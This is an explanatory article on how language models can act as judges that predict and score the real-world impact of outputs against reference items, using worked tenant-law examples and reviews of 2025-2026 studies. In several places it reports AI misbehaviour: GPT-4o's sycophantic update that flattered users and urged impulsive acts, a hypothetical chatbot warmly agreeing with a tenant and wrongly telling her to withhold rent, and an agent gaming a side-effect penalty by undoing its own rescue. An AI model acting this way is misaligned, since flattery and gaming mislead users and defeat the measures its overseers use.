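# Using a language model to estimate the expected impact of outputs and score them against reference items

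## What does it mean to score an output by its expected impact?

Scoring an output by its expected impact means rating a piece of generated text, such as a chatbot's reply, a research summary or a draft policy, by its likely effects. A language model predicts those effects, puts a value on them, and compares the result with reference items whose impact people already know or have agreed on. There is no standard method, so anyone who wants to score outputs this way has to combine work on model judges, simulating consequences, comparative judgment and forecasting.

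### From a tenant's question to a score

Suppose that in June 2026 a landlord in England texts his tenant to say she must be out by the end of the month, and gives no reason. She asks a chatbot whether she has to go. In a UK survey by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, 233 of the 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it. Evictions, deposits and rent featured prominently in the conversations they shared (JUSTICE, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*).

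The reply correctly tells her that her landlord needs a legal ground to evict her, has to use the right form and must usually give four months' notice, and that he has to go to court if she stays on after a valid notice. The UK government's *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants* explains that landlords have not been able to use the "no fault" section 21 process since 1 May 2026. A model relying on older text could easily have given the opposite advice.

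A second model, the judge, receives the question and the reply. It lists the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, once with the reply and once without it, and gives each outcome a value. The figures here are only for illustration.

| What happens | Value | Probability with the reply | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves a home she could have kept | −100 | 10% | 30% |
| She stays, and the landlord drops the demand or starts again lawfully | 0 | 80% | 65% |
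| She stays, and the quarrel turns into a long and costly dispute | −60 | 10% | 5% |

Multiplying each outcome's probability by its value and adding the results gives −16 with the reply and −33 without it, so the reply's expected impact is +17. The reply makes an ugly dispute more likely, but its expected impact is still positive because it makes a needless move much less likely.

A score of 17 means little to anyone who did not choose the scale. Reference items, which are examples with a known or agreed impact, give it context. Suppose a panel of housing advisers has agreed on three: a polite reply with nothing usable in it (0), a reply explaining how to challenge a rent increase above the market rate (+10), and a reply that stops an unlawful lock-out (+40). The judge compares the new reply with each and expects it to do more good than the rent advice and less than the lock-out advice. That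 places it between 10 and 40, which fits the direct estimate. If the comparisons had placed it below 10, the prediction, the valuation or the comparison would have been wrong, and someone would have to find out which. With more items and comparisons, a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model can turn the wins and losses into positions on a scale.

The judge should state its assumptions along with its final score. For example, it might report a score of +17, with a range of 10 to 40, and explain that this counts only the effects on the tenant over the next few months, compared with her having no chatbot to ask.

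### A language model as a judge

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then adjust it so that it answers questions and follows instructions. In one common method, described in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers train a separate model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its ratings as the reward in further training of the language model.

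Using such a model as a judge requires only a prompt containing the item, the question and the scale, and the verdict is read from the model's continuation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a study of models that turn harmful after further training, includes a typical example. The judge receives a question and a model's answer, and rates how well the answer aligns with human values on a scale from 0 to 100. It must return a number even when it is unsure. This is pointwise scoring, in which one output gets a number without being compared to another. It is quick, but the prompt in this example contains only the text of the exchange. It leaves out who asked, what that person did afterwards and what else they had read, so consequences can affect the score only as far as the model infers them from the text.

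The alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two items and picks the one with the greater impact (or, in most existing work, the better one). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of model judges, compares the two methods. Pointwise scores can miss small differences between two answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparisons are less prone to these problems but require many more judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Comparing every pair takes 190 judgments for 20 items and 4,950 for 100. The study also tested giving the judge a reference solution, such as the worked answer to a mathematics problem. A reference solution correctly answers the same question as the output being judged, whereas a reference item in impact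 scoring may answer a quite different question and is useful because its impact is known.

The same study found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Judges of this kind soon spread from comparing chatbots to supplying the preferences used in training, as *FairJudge* (2026) reviews. But GPT-4 had matched people's choice of the reply they liked better, and nobody had tracked what effects the replies had in the world.

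### The formula and the choices it leaves open

Written out, the quantity in the tenant's case is

Expected impact of *x* = E[*V* | *x* is used] − E[*V* | baseline]

where *x* is the output, *V* is the value of what follows, and E stands for the average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The baseline is what would have happened without the output.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses something close to the first term. It takes the expectation of a user's utility, defined as the sum of rewards over the states of the world and the user's actions after a conversation with an AI system, with later rewards discounted. It does this because in many settings a reply's benefit comes from the decisions people make after reading it, rather than from its wording. Expected impact also subtracts the value of what would have happened anyway.

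None of this determines what goes into *V*. The table above left out the tenant's anxiety and the cost of a new flat, and a judge that included them would get a different number. The table also left out the landlord. If he needs the flat for himself, he loses the months his tenant gains, so counting both people could make the 17 much smaller. *V* also depends on the period it covers. Over one month, the reply let the tenant keep her home. But the landlord may come back with a valid notice and she may have to leave in the winter, in which case the benefit over a year is that she had more time to find another flat.

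The baseline can change the result more than any of these. A tenant without the chatbot may still get help elsewhere. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reports that chatbot users in the UK survey used 3.7 sources of help on average, and only 6% relied on AI alone. Suppose this tenant would otherwise have called an advice line, which would already have reduced the chance of a needless move to 12% and the chance of a costly dispute to 8%. The baseline is then worth −16.8, and the impact of the same reply falls from +17 to +0.8.

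*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on weighing up proposals that use public money, settles most of these choices in advance. It defines value as value to UK residents and always keeps "business as usual" on the shortlist as the benchmark. Analysts count costs and benefits over a proposal's whole lifetime, discount the later ones, use words or other units for effects they cannot price, and examine which groups and places gain or lose. They also correct for a proven tendency to be too optimistic. A judge told only to "rate the impact" still has to make all these choices, and nobody reading the score can tell how it made them.

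### An older meaning of "impact"

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, already had something it called an impact measure, and it works almost the other way round. There the worry is an agent that does its task and wrecks something else on the way, such as a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers left the equipment out of its instructions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed charging the agent for side effects:

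Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *s* is the agent's situation, *a* is an action and ∅ is the choice to do nothing. Each *Q*ᵢ measures how well the agent could go on to achieve auxiliary goal *i*. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus a multiple of the scaled penalty. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their small grid worlds.

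Both formulas subtract a baseline, and the choice of baseline causes problems for both. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may rescue a vase from disposal, collect its reward, and then dispose of the vase so that the world matches the baseline. Turner and colleagues chose to compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

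The penalty differs from expected impact because the vertical bars make it count every change, even a gain in ability, and the auxiliary goals need not reflect anything people want. An action that did enormous good would still incur a large penalty if it greatly altered what the agent could do next. Good effects raise expected impact and bad ones lower it, which makes it useful for ranking outputs but also makes it depend on somebody's view of what is good. Work on the penalty approach continues, for instance in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

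### Four things a score may measure

A number labelled "impact" may in practice track the quality of the text, people's immediate approval, the realised impact, or the alignment of the model that wrote it. These are often correlated, but the label matters when they differ.

A well-written output can still give bad advice. Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, describes a client who came to a university housing clinic with nine legal grounds against her landlord, confidently worded, logically ordered and visibly shaped by AI. The underlying problems were real, but some of the advice was incomplete and some was subtly wrong. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recalls that New York City's official chatbot for businesses gave confident answers that would have led to illegal behaviour if followed, including that landlords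 could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The reporting does not establish whether anyone followed them. A score for one reply also does not carry over to the next. THE CITY (2024) reported that when reporters asked the same bot a tenant lawyer's question about withholding rent, in identical words, the replies differed drastically from the one the lawyer had received.

User approval is appealing as a score largely because it is easy to collect, but users can approve of outputs that leave them worse off. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that an exchange might leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. In user feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for this got more thumbs-up than average. The researchers could see the chats but not what happened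 to users afterwards, so they mostly rated potential, and their evidence bears more on expected impact than on realised impact. Liang and colleagues could measure outcomes because they simulated people choosing products, restaurants and courses on a chatbot's advice. They also ran an online study with human participants. In the simulated shop, training a sales assistant on immediate feedback steadily raised customers' satisfaction, while the value they got from their purchases fell below zero.

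Realised impact is what the output led to, as far as anyone can observe it. Marcus's *The new public defender* describes how Lynn White, a Californian facing eviction from her mobile home, used ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity in her case. She had lost the first round with a lawyer's help. On appeal she got the eviction overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties, according to the San Antonio Observer's *ChatGPT, Your Honor. Americans Are Ditching Lawyers for AI*. This outcome is on record, but nobody can observe the baseline, which is what would have happened without the AI tools. A different lawyer might have found the same procedural errors. The outcome is also only one of those that were possible, so a reply with a poor expected impact can turn out well.

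Alignment is a property of the model, while the other three are properties of a text or of what happens after it. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) points out that a model that refuses a harmful request after weighing the consequences produces the same refusal as one in which a keyword triggered a filter. Inferring that a model is aligned from a good score therefore requires a separate argument. The other measures can also miss a bad output. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its own tests had generally looked good and trial users had liked the update, yet its published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage this behaviour. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to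 too much focus on short-term feedback.

All four can differ for a single reply. Suppose the tenant, now angry, tells the chatbot that her landlord has no rights at all. The reply explains the notice clearly and correctly, but it agrees with her a little too warmly and adds that she can stop paying rent until he apologises. Late rent is one of the lawful grounds for evicting her. She gives the reply a thumbs-up. Before the rent is due, she goes to a Citizens Advice appointment she had already booked, the adviser corrects the error, and she pays.

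| What the score measures | What one would have to look at | Result for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the text | The wording, checked against the law | Mixed: clear, mostly right, one serious error |
| Immediate approval | The tenant's reaction | High |
| Realised impact | What she did, against what she would have done anyway | About zero |
| Alignment | What the model pursues, over many such exchanges | Poor, if it goes for agreement where its developers wanted accuracy |

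The reply still had a negative expected impact, because many tenants in her position would have had no appointment and would have withheld the rent. A judge would have been right to give the reply a low score, and the good outcome in her case would not be evidence against that score.

### Gooen's proposal

Much of the earlier work on valuing whole projects and pieces of writing comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) had six researchers each spend an hour or two estimating the relative value of 15 very different documents through pairwise comparisons. Their results varied widely, and the same person could give different answers when a similar comparison was posed in another form.

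One of the six was Ozzie Gooen, who leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). QURI attributes part of the difficulty to converting everything into one unit. For example, a dollar might be worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and five dollars between 0.005 and 500. If the two ranges are treated as independent, one dollar seems to have roughly a one-in-three chance of being worth more than five. This is wrong because the uncertainty is about the exchange rate between money and health, which affects both sums alike and cancels out when they are compared directly. QURI therefore suggested storing ratios between items, as probability distributions, and expected that language models might one day generate them. The estimates would still need a clear baseline and a stated notion of value.

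Gooen later sketched an experiment using language models. One option was to estimate each project's value in dollars from a particular funder, as a probability distribution, but Gooen thought this too hard for a first attempt because it combines several uncertainties in one figure. Ratios were nicer in theory but needed costly software. Gooen proposed starting with a plain rank order by expected value, which was inelegant but easy to collect and score. Competitors would rank a public list of perhaps 20 to 100 blog posts, papers and interventions, and could add a written defence. A language model would read all the entries and produce its own ranking, and the entry closest to it would win a cash prize. Gooen expected mediocre results at first, and preferred a model to human judges mainly because people could double the cost. The Foresight Institute's profile page, *Ozzie Gooen*, lists a related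 2026 project on having language models evaluate strategy documents about the long-term future.

One reader objected that the plan did not separate how good a piece is on its topic from how much the topic matters. A rank order also hides the size of the differences in impact. First and second place may be nearly equal or a thousandfold apart, and only reference items of known impact could show which. A more serious problem is that the model's own ordering decides the prize, so winning shows only that an entry matched that ordering. Checking whether the ordering is right would require some record of what the posts and papers led to.

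## How does a language model predict what a text will lead to?

When asked directly what a text will lead to, a language model may base its answer more on how the text sounds than on what would happen. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) found that safety-trained models rely too heavily on surface cues and fail to reason about real-world consequences. Most methods therefore split the prediction into smaller questions about who might be affected, what might happen to them, how likely that is, and how much it would matter.

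SafetyAnalyst, a system from 2024, lists the effects on each person or group and adds them up. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead follows chains of events in which one effect causes the next. Both methods come from safety research and mainly identify harm, so neither gives an expected impact without further steps.

### Adding up harms and benefits

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, wanted to decide whether a chatbot should answer a given request. Their system starts by assuming that it does, helpfully and in detail. A language model then lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the answer might affect. For each stakeholder it lists actions that might harm or benefit them, and for each action the possible effects. Every effect gets three labels:

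- likelihood: low (under 30%), medium (30% to 70%) or high (over 70%)
- extent: minor, significant, substantial or major
- immediacy: immediate or downstream

For example, if someone asks how phishing scams work, one branch of the resulting tree runs from people at risk of phishing, through fraud, to financial loss. That effect has medium likelihood and substantial extent.

Large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 18.5 million of these features for 18,901 requests. Li and colleagues used them to train two small models, one to list harms and one to list benefits. A fixed formula then turns the tree into a harmfulness score:

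*H* = Σ γ × *W*(action) × *W*(likelihood) × *W*(extent) × *W*(immediacy)

The sum runs over every effect of every action on every stakeholder. Each *W* is the weight of a category, such as "deception" or "high likelihood", and γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. Harms raise the score, benefits lower it, and a score above zero means the request is unsafe. Li and colleagues fitted all 28 adjustable numbers to 500 labeled requests, half of them harmful, but a user can also set them by hand.

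The phishing question scored −0.05, just on the safe side. Its largest harm added 0.21, and each of its three largest benefits subtracted 0.13. A company more worried about financial loss could increase the weight on it and change the rating to "unsafe". But all three benefits were versions of the same one, people gaining accurate information about phishing, so it was counted three times. Models differ a lot in how finely they divide their lists. For harmful requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro listed 10.7 stakeholders on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed 22.

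Li and colleagues tested SafetyAnalyst on six sets of requests, about 17,000 in total. They used F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a system catches most of the harmful requests and most of what it flags is harmful. SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2, GPT-4 with a simple prompt averaged 81.6, and WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier, averaged 71.7. SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard depends on one large set that supplied more than half of the requests. WildGuard did better on four of the six sets and was faster, taking 0.22 seconds per request compared with 6.12 for SafetyAnalyst. Listing the consequences gave people reasons they could inspect, but it did not make SafetyAnalyst's verdicts more accurate than GPT-4's.

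The fitted weights are a poor guide to impact. Low-likelihood effects counted for almost nothing, a benefit counted for 7.59% as much as a harm, and every extent above "minor" counted the same. When Li and colleagues shuffled the extent labels at random, F1 on one set fell only from 90.9 to 90.7, while shuffling the likelihood labels cut it to 82.0. These results make sense because the weights were fitted only to reproduce "safe" and "harmful" labels. A score for expected impact would have to count losing a home as worse than losing a weekend.

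Good sorting also doesn't show that the predicted effects were right. Li and colleagues paid 126 people to check samples of the features. Excluding "unsure" answers, the raters found only 54.4% of the small models' harmful effects and 56.1% of the beneficial ones plausible. They accepted 73.4% of the likelihood labels on harms. The system can also miss the most important effect. Given a request for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, it did not identify the physical harm to the babies.

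The formula also has no baseline. Someone who wants to know how phishing works can find out from a search engine, so many of the listed harms and benefits would happen anyway. To estimate expected impact, one would have to build a second tree for the world without the answer and subtract its result from that of the first.

### Following one event to the next

SafetyAnalyst goes from an action to its effects and stops there, apart from marking some effects as downstream. Sun and colleagues keep going. Their method works like this:

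1. It starts from the user's question and a draft answer.
2. A language model proposes events that the answer could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. The search is breadth-first, which means that it completes each level before starting the next.
3. Each event gets a likelihood (low, medium or high, given the events before it), a time horizon (days, months or years) and a severity (low, medium or high).
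4. The search ends at a set depth, or when every event on the newest level has a low likelihood.
5. The method ranks the events by likelihood and severity, keeps the top ones, and asks which groups of people each would affect.
6. The model describes how each group would fare and what would worry them. Those simulated reactions, with a summary of the main events, go into a prompt to rewrite the answer.

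For the earlier bad advice that a tenant can stop paying rent until her landlord apologises, the first level might contain "the landlord gives notice for late rent" and "the landlord apologises". The levels below the notice might contain a court hearing, then the loss of the flat, then a change of school for her children. The children would be one affected group, and the chatbot would receive their simulated reaction as a reason to change its advice.

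To test this, Sun and colleagues drew 100 prompts from each of three safety datasets and compared their rewritten answers with those from three other methods. In chain-of-thought, the model reasons step by step before answering; in best-of-N, it writes several answers and keeps the best; and in debate, several copies of a model criticise one another. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o picked a winner or declared a tie, and the researchers alternated the order of the answers. The first figure in each cell is the win rate when Vicuna, an older open model, wrote the answers and GPT-4o-mini predicted the consequences. The second is the rate when GPT-4o-mini did both.

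| Event-graph method against | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 95% / 99% | 83% / 71% | 61% / 55% |
| Best-of-N | 95% / 99% | 77% / 62% | 52% / 52% |
| Debate | 92% / 99% | 76% / 61% | 54% / 50% |

The lead on SafeRLHF was smaller when one model did both jobs, which suggests that Vicuna had gained partly from a better model's knowledge. WildGuardMix includes long stories that disguise a harmful request, and the predictions for these often missed the point. The 50% win rate in the last cell came with a 39% loss rate. No human judged these comparisons and nobody acted on the answers, so the results show only which answers GPT-4o preferred. An answer that spells out possible consequences may look safer to a judge even if those consequences are unlikely.

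Sun and colleagues also made a new set of 100 prompts about indirect harm. These contain nothing openly harmful, but acting on the answer could still do damage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts and human annotators checked them. The event-graph method improved the detection of harmful prompts by more than 20%. The labeling process may have given it some advantage, because the annotators read a model's draft of the long-term consequences before deciding whether the reasoning was sound, and the event-graph method writes similar drafts.

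The researchers based one case on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, leaving out names and dates. They wrote a question from an imaginary car engineer who wants software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine. The first answer explained how to build it. The simulation predicted an investigation and public outcry, and the revised answer advised strongly against it. The forecast was right, but a model trained on text about the scandal could have recognised the case without any names.

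It is also hard to know whether the predictions themselves improved the answers. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) studied models that imagine the outcomes of their actions in a simulated household. Much of the benefit came from restating, at the moment of choice, information the model already had. The paper recommends adding a placebo to such tests. For Sun and colleagues' method, the placebo could be feedback of the same length containing general reminders, or consequences copied from a different question. If the placebo improved the answers just as much, the improvement would not be due to the event graph.

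### When a small probability decides the sign

Suppose another tenant's heating has broken down, and a chatbot suggests that she withhold part of the rent until the landlord repairs it. The advice might save her money, get her evicted, or lead the landlord to fix the neighbours' heating too. The figures are invented, and each probability is how much the advice raises the chance of that outcome.

| Effect of the advice | Value | Probability | Value × probability |
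|---|---|---|---|
| She saves money | +€300 | 0.60 | +€180 |
| The landlord evicts her | −€5,000 | 0.05 | −€250 |
| The neighbours benefit | +€200 | 0.10 | +€20 |
| Total | | | −€50 |

If the chance of eviction is 0.03, that line becomes −€150 and the total becomes +€50, so a drop of two percentage points changes the advice's estimated effect from harmful to helpful. The chance of saving money would have to rise by 33 points to change the total by the same amount.

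The total is zero when the probability of eviction is 4%. A judge, human or machine, could rarely tell from everyday experience whether the real probability is above or below that. Even a record of 400 tenants who followed the same advice would leave a standard error of about one percentage point. In a case like this, the judge would do better to report the threshold, "harmful if the extra risk of eviction is above 4%", than to present −50 as if it were a measurement.

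Both methods tend to leave out the eviction. SafetyAnalyst's fitted weights are close to zero for unlikely effects, however bad they are. Sun and colleagues' search stops when only unlikely events remain, and they suggest pruning unlikely branches early to save computing. Dropping unlikely events is reasonable when their effects are small, but here it would remove the largest item in the table and leave a total of +€200.

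### Putting a number on "unlikely"

Labels make the problem worse. "Low", "medium" and "high" have an order, but the distances between them are undefined, so "low likelihood times high severity" can't be calculated until someone assigns numbers to the labels. In the tenant's case, the saving has a medium likelihood by SafetyAnalyst's definitions, and the other two effects have a low one. With these same labels, the total is −€570 using the middle of each band (50% for medium and 15% for low), but +€150 if "low" gets a weight of zero, which is close to what the fitted system does.

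Models and people also interpret everyday words such as "unlikely" and "possible" differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 such expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers for most of the rest. The widest gap was at "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People also disagreed with each other about this word, some taking it to mean barely possible and others about fifty-fifty. If a judge called the tenant's eviction "possible", that line of the table would come to −€2,550 using the models' average and −€1,850 using the human one, though the judge's own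 estimate may have been 5%.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the same model to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B was off by an average of 27.7 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. In the tenant example, even an error of 4.5 points is more than enough to change the sign.

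In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models received lists of predicted probabilities and chose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The score measured whether they used stronger phrases for higher probabilities. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and most of the smaller models did much worse. GPT-5.4's phrases also differed from published expert definitions by only 8 percentage points on average. But when the task was to describe how uncertain the prediction was, it scored only 0.37, or 0.57 on an alternative measure based on the spread of the probabilities. So when a model used as a judge says "unlikely, but I'm not sure", the word "unlikely" is more informative than the statement that it isn't sure.

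Giving the models the exact statistics did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than reading the data. All nine models also tended to pick phrases that were too strong. The word-to-number results would suggest the opposite, because a model that reads "unlikely" as a higher number than people do should sound too cautious when it writes the word. The studies used different models and phrases, but a correction for how models read likelihood words may well be wrong for how they write them.

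Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numbers people assign to 115 expressions of likelihood, with an average of 336 ratings each. They first used these numbers to interpret how sure models were of their own answers. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but failed for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. They also fitted a separate conversion table for each model, which gives each expression a number based on how often the model's answers are correct when it uses that expression. Doing the same for predicted events would require a record of which ones happened.

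Asking the model for a percentage avoids translating words into a number. The percentage may still be wrong, but a figure like "5%" can be used in a multiplication, and someone can later check it against real outcomes.

### How errors build up along a chain

A chain of events multiplies probabilities as well as values. In Sun and colleagues' graph, each label gives an event's likelihood if the earlier events have happened. If every link in a chain of five has a 70% chance, the last event has a chance of only 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Under SafetyAnalyst's definitions, each link is nearly "high" but the last event is "low". A story can therefore be unlikely even if each step sounds convincing. An event in the graph can also have several causes, so adding up the probabilities of the routes to it would count some cases twice.

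All this assumes that the links are right. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) considers the chance of at least one error in a series of predicted steps. If errors are independent and ε is the chance of an error at each step, that chance over *n* steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step has a 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 41% after five steps and 65% after ten. The paper adds that errors need not be independent, since a wrong prediction can influence the decisions that follow. If a model wrongly assumes that the tenant has no savings, that mistake may lead it to predict a loan, missed repayments and a bad credit record. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own simulations, where 71.6% of the errors were failures of cause and effect and only 1.4% were factual.

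Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, measured how prediction errors build up in text-based simulations, where the true outcome is known. In one of them, CEO-Bench, a model is given a series of decisions and has to predict a simulated company's cash, customers and unresolved problems. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 out of 100 when predicting one step ahead and 69.5 at ten steps.

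The usual approach feeds each predicted state back into the model as the starting point for the next prediction. Wang and colleagues instead trained a model to write out all the changes in a single pass, and used ordinary code to apply them. When they planted a false fact, an extra loss of $5,000 a week, the step-by-step model's score fell by 11.1 points on average and the single-pass model's by 1.7. Some of that difference came from extra training, since the score of an earlier version of the single-pass model fell by 5.4.

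In another test, they took one company history, continued it under different plans, such as aggressive growth or cost cutting, and asked models to predict the result of one plan. The two standard models, which predicted from the raw history, were slightly worse at telling the plans' results apart than a forecaster that could not see the plan. Only the full single-pass method reliably beat that forecaster. Expected impact depends on the difference a particular decision makes, and a model can get that difference wrong even when it forecasts a company's cash, or a tenant's year, quite well.

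Branching, in which a model explores several possible next events instead of one, helps when the model might otherwise predict only a single sequence of events. It can include both the apology and the eviction. The number of events grows quickly, since five levels contain 1,364 events if each event leads to four others. Branching also can't add a possibility that the model never generates, like the harm from the honey. Sun and colleagues also tried a depth-first search, which follows one chain until it reaches an unlikely event and then goes back for others, and got similar win rates.

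Repeated sampling means asking for the same prediction many times and averaging the answers. Averaging 25 independent runs cuts the random part of the error to a fifth. But if every run puts the probability of the eviction at 5% when the real figure is 3%, the average of a thousand runs is still 5%, and the estimated impact is still −€50. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

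Better models do not always make fewer of these shared mistakes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave about 30 models the start of a fast-growing series, such as an epidemic, and asked for a range of future values. At long horizons the more capable models gave worse ranges, because they raised the top of the range to follow growth that often stopped. When the growth was linear and a similar crash followed, the more capable models did better. Telling models that the trend might not continue made little difference in two of the three real-world datasets where the researchers tried it. On a series from Brazil's hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

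The impact of a post that might spread widely, or of advice that a chatbot gives to millions of people, could grow fast and then stop, unlike the impact of one reply to one tenant. A judge that extrapolates the early growth will overrate the impact, and running the judge again will probably give the same answer.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several ways of limiting the damage, including shorter horizons, combinations of models, and returning regularly to observed evidence. In the tenant's case, the model could predict up to the landlord's reply, find out what he said, and predict again. A judge that scores a text before anyone has read it can't do this, so the later parts of its chain deserve much less trust than the first.

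### Simulating the reader

The first step in almost any chain of effects is a person reading the text, and some work from 2026 concentrates on that step. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measures what people learn from science news by asking them the same questions before and after they read it. The gain is the second score minus the first, which accounts for what the reader already knew. In the first study, 30 students read about 30 topics. They answered about 80% of the questions correctly after a news article, 75% after the paper's abstract and 49% after a social media post.

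The researchers then built a simulated reader. It answers the questions from background knowledge, reads the article, and writes a short note of what it remembers. It then answers the questions again from the note, without seeing the article. It may answer "I do not know". Each time, it gives a probability for each option, and the program draws an answer using those probabilities.

Simpler versions matched real readers poorly. Soós and colleagues compared the mix of correct, wrong and "don't know" answers from simulated and real readers, using a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two mixes are identical. Asking the model to answer like a student gave 4.95, because its answers showed too much knowledge and never included "I don't know". Adding five reader personalities lowered the mismatch only to 4.90, and the memory note lowered it to 4.61. Allowing "I do not know" reduced it to 0.38,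 and drawing answers from stated probabilities reduced it to 0.02. The mismatch on individual questions was still 1.93, much higher than for the overall mix.

The simulator was still useful for choosing between systems. Soós and colleagues used it to select training articles for a small news-writing model, then tested that model against the best automatic alternative with real readers. Readers of the new model's articles achieved 77.7% of their possible improvement, compared with 71.9% for the alternative. The simulator had predicted the right direction but much lower levels, 37.8% and 33.0%. The simple before-and-after gain differed by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On individual topics, simulated and human gains were only weakly related. These results are reasonable evidence that a simulated reader can help compare two ways of writing, but they give little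 support for using it to score a single article.

A text's impact also depends on what people do after they learn something from it. A simulated tenant could show whether a reply leaves people understanding that they must keep paying rent, but whether they then pay depends on their money, their temper and their landlord.

Other simulators model users in more detail. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a simulated user writes a private thought about the assistant's last reply before each new message, rates the reply from 1 to 5, and notes whether it followed instructions. The ratings are meant to match those of real users, so they predict approval, which can differ from benefit. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates people's daily lives over a longer period, tracking their changing states and a shared environment so that earlier actions can affect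 later events. In one 60-day run, it produced more storylines that an evaluator judged meaningful, and fewer near-repeats, than four simpler methods. Predicting the effects of advice over two months requires a coherent simulation, but a coherent simulation can still be inaccurate.

*LitArc-Bench* (2026), a test of how readers' feelings change as they move through Chinese texts, also warns that a simulation can produce plausible overall results without accurately representing different readers. It therefore keeps each person's responses separate and compares each reader with the others to measure how much real people agree. The same precaution makes sense when estimating impact, because a reply that helps most tenants a little may badly mislead a few, including the most vulnerable, and simulating only an average tenant would not reveal that harm.

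## How is an output scored against reference items?

After a judge predicts what a text will lead to, it can compare the text with reference items instead of picking a score. A formula then calculates the score from those comparisons.

### Why comparison helps

Language models can be insensitive to size when they rate things one at a time. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chatbots to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each sum came in a separate prompt, the ratings barely changed with the size of the sum.

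The relationship between a sum and its rating was described with a curve in which the rating is proportional to the sum raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the sum doubles the rating, while an exponent near 0 means that the size of the sum hardly affects the rating. The nine models' exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums together in one list, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98.

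| Exponent | How many times higher a hundredfold larger outcome scores |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (lowest when rated alone) | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.37 (highest when rated alone) | 5.5 |
| 0.95 | 79 |

If a judge scored each reply by raising its impact to the power of 0.2, three replies that each saved someone an hour would together score higher than one that saved a hundred hours.

In separate prompts, eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the very top of the scale but losses of the same size only halfway to the bottom. A judge that rated this way would understate harm. In the joint list, the difference vanished for GPT-5 nano and was slightly reversed for Kimi K2.5. Showing the models their own earlier ratings helped only partly. The exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 on average, and in some runs the models still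 gave almost every gain the same rating. In a second experiment, about rises and falls in a stock's price, the ratings were also nearly proportional when the models rated everything together.

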